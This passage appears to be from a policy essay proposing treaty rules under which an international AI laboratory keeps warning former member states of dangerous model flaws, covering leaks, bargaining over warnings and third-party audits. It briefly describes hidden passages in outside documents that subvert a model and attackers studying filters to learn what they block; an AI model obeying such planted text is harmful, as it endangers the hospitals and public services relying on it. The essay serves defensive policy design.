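Agreements between national AI institutes are a weaker precedent. In April 2024, Britain and the United States agreed in a memorandum of understanding that their institutes would work together on testing. British governments use such memorandums for commitments that are not legally binding, so either side can stop cooperating without breaching a treaty. The international network of AI institutes, launched that November, began with a mission statement rather than a treaty. It is unclear whether any agreement between institutes requires the partners to keep sending warnings after it ends.

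### A better rule in plain words

A laboratory's founders could combine the nuclear convention's warning to any endangered state with aviation's two-way reporting. Their treaty might provide that:

1. These duties last for as long as the former member runs the laboratory's model or one derived from it. The former member must say which versions it runs and name an office that can receive warnings at any hour.
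2. The laboratory must warn that office of a dangerous flaw within 72 hours of confirming it, and no later than it warns current members.
3. The warning must identify the affected versions, the likely harm and the precautions to take. It may leave out how to trigger the flaw, unless the former member cannot protect itself without knowing.
4. The laboratory must supply any filter or software fix free of charge, at most seven days after current members receive it. If only a retrained model removes the flaw, the laboratory must offer hosted access to that model for essential public services for up to a year.
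5. The former member must report dangerous flaws and serious incidents to the laboratory within 72 hours of confirming them. It may not publish details of an attack until a fix is ready.
6. Neither side may delay a warning because of an unpaid debt or any other dispute.
7. No member, including the host state, may forbid a warning. A member may ask an independent safety officer to hold back the details of an attack, but not the existence of the danger or the precautions.
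8. A former member may take a dispute over these duties to an arbitrator, who must rule within days.

The laboratory would have to report the flaws it knew about, but the treaty could end routine testing of a model three years after its release. If the laboratory later discovered, while working on a newer model, a flaw that the older one shared, it would still have to warn anyone running the older model.

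In the example, the former member would receive the warning on the same day as the current members. Its hospitals could stop the model from reading outside documents until the filter arrived, at most two weeks after the discovery. If the hospitals had found the flaw first, the laboratory would have heard within three days and could have checked whether its newer models had the same flaw.

### Why both sides would gain

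A dangerous flaw in the former member's copy of a model could cause damage outside its territory. The former member's hospitals may treat citizens of current members, and its ministries may hold files that those members shared in confidence. An attacker who took control of a powerful model there could use it against networks anywhere. Withholding a warning about the flaw would leave the copy in the former member's hands and make it more dangerous.

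The former member's reports can also help the current members. Developers often build new models from old ones or reuse training data and methods, so a flaw in one version may well exist in the next. If a fault appears once in every ten million requests and the former member's public services send a million requests a day, they would encounter it once every ten days on average. Staff might not notice it every time, but a reporting duty would give the laboratory a chance to learn about a fault that its own tests had missed.

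A former member would get some of this protection without paying for the testing behind it. The treaty could require it to pay a share, as long as the laboratory had to send the warnings even if the former member didn't pay. The laboratory would test the model for its current members anyway, so the subsidy would be small, and few governments would leave just to save that money.

### Leaks

Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and a former member might have poor security or hostile intentions. A warning can also reveal more than its author intends. An attacker could study the laboratory's filter to work out what it blocks, much as GLM 5.3 worked out Firefox's flaws from the published fixes.

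This is the best reason to separate the precautions from the fix. The hospitals can stop accepting outside documents without knowing what the hidden passage looks like. The seven-day delay gives current members time to install the filter before a copy goes abroad. Some risk remains, because an instruction to stop reading outside documents is itself a clue. A vaguer warning would reveal less, but the hospitals might ignore it or switch off a system that was safe to use.

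The case is hardest if the other members expelled the state for misusing a model or are at war with it. Its patients would still be at risk, but its intelligence agencies might use the warning to attack members that had not yet protected themselves. The treaty could let the safety officer delay even the basic warning in such a case until the current members had installed a fix, but for no more than perhaps 14 days. That would weaken the rule, but few governments would sign a treaty that required them to alert an enemy immediately.

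### Bargaining over warnings

Safety warnings are tempting to bargain with because the recipient may badly need them. The laboratory might withhold one until the former member paid its debts. A former member that found a serious flaw might ask for new model weights in exchange for reporting it. Unrelated disputes already disrupt technical cooperation, as when Spain's demands over Gibraltar held up Britain's entry into an EU defense project.

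A ban on linking warnings to other disputes would help, but a laboratory that suspected the former member of hiding flaws could still use the Vienna Convention to stop its warnings. The convention can allow one side to suspend its own obligations if the other seriously breaches the treaty. The founders should therefore rule out suspending basic warnings. The laboratory could instead respond by withholding attack details or ending the former member's hosted access.

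It would be harder to stop the laboratory from exaggerating a flaw to persuade the former member to abandon its copy and buy hosted access. An independent tester could check the claim, much as Whitehouse vouched for the cryptographic discovery to people who could not see the evidence. The former member would need to trust the tester, so both sides should choose one before a dispute arises.

### Inspectors from a former member

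A former member might want its own inspectors inside the laboratory to check that it was receiving every warning. The other members would have good reason to refuse, because inspectors with access to the incident files could learn about the newest models, their security and the weaknesses of the governments that use them. The EU shut Britain out of Galileo's security plans partly to keep such knowledge from a state that was leaving.

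A former member that holds the weights can test the model at home without anyone's permission, but it cannot check whether the laboratory knows of flaws that those tests missed. An auditor from a third country could check this by comparing the laboratory's register of known flaws with the warnings the laboratory had sent the former member. The auditor would tell the former member only whether the warnings had left anything out.

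The UK institute's tests suggest that such outside scrutiny is feasible. The institute, a government body, tested an American company's models with their safeguards switched off, presumably with the company's cooperation. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test on a purpose-built network, which let the testers measure the models' abilities without attacking a real company. An auditor checking the laboratory's warnings could use a similar separate site and examine only the versions that former members run, so the laboratory would not have to show it any model still in development.
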